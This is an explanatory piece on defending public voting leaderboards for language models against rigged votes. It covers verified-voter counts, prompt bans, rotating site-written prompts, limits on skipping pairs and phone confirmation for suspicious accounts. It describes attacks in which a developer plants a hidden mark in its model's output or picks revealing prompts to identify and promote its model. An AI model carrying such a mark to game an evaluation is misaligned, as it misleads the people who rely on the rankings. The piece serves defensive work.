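Optional logins, which LMArena once planned, don't stop dishonest raters unless the site treats anonymous votes differently. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* recommends counting only verified users' votes in the official ranking, and treating a gap between two leaderboards as a possible sign of manipulation. If verified voters chose model A 60% of the time and unverified voters chose it 54% of the time, the difference could arise because a tenth of the unverified voters always voted against A, or because people who are willing to log in have different tastes from people who aren't.

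A ban on repeated prompts raises the cost of each interaction to $2.20, which pays for 50 answers from each of 30 models ($1.28 for ten commercial models and $0.92 for 20 open ones). The ban does little against a developer that has put a hidden mark in its own model's text, because the mark works on any prompt.

The site could go further and supply the prompts itself. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* proposes a large, changing pool of prompts written by language models, in which the site retires each prompt after limited use. Attackers could then no longer choose questions that reveal which model is answering or that suit the model they favour. But the votes would no longer cover the questions people want to ask, and covering those was one of the main reasons for letting the public vote.

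Fleisig and colleagues also propose stopping people from requesting many pairs without voting. An attacker who has to vote on all 65 pairs to reach one target leaves a much longer record. The rule would annoy honest users who only want to read the answers, so a site might apply it only after someone has skipped many pairs.

How much a false accusation harms an honest voter also depends on what the site does next. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes systems that respond to suspicious behaviour by making further actions harder. In the example with a cutoff of 14 votes out of 20, the 650 honest voters could keep their votes by each confirming a phone number once, while someone with 650 false accounts would need 650 phone numbers.
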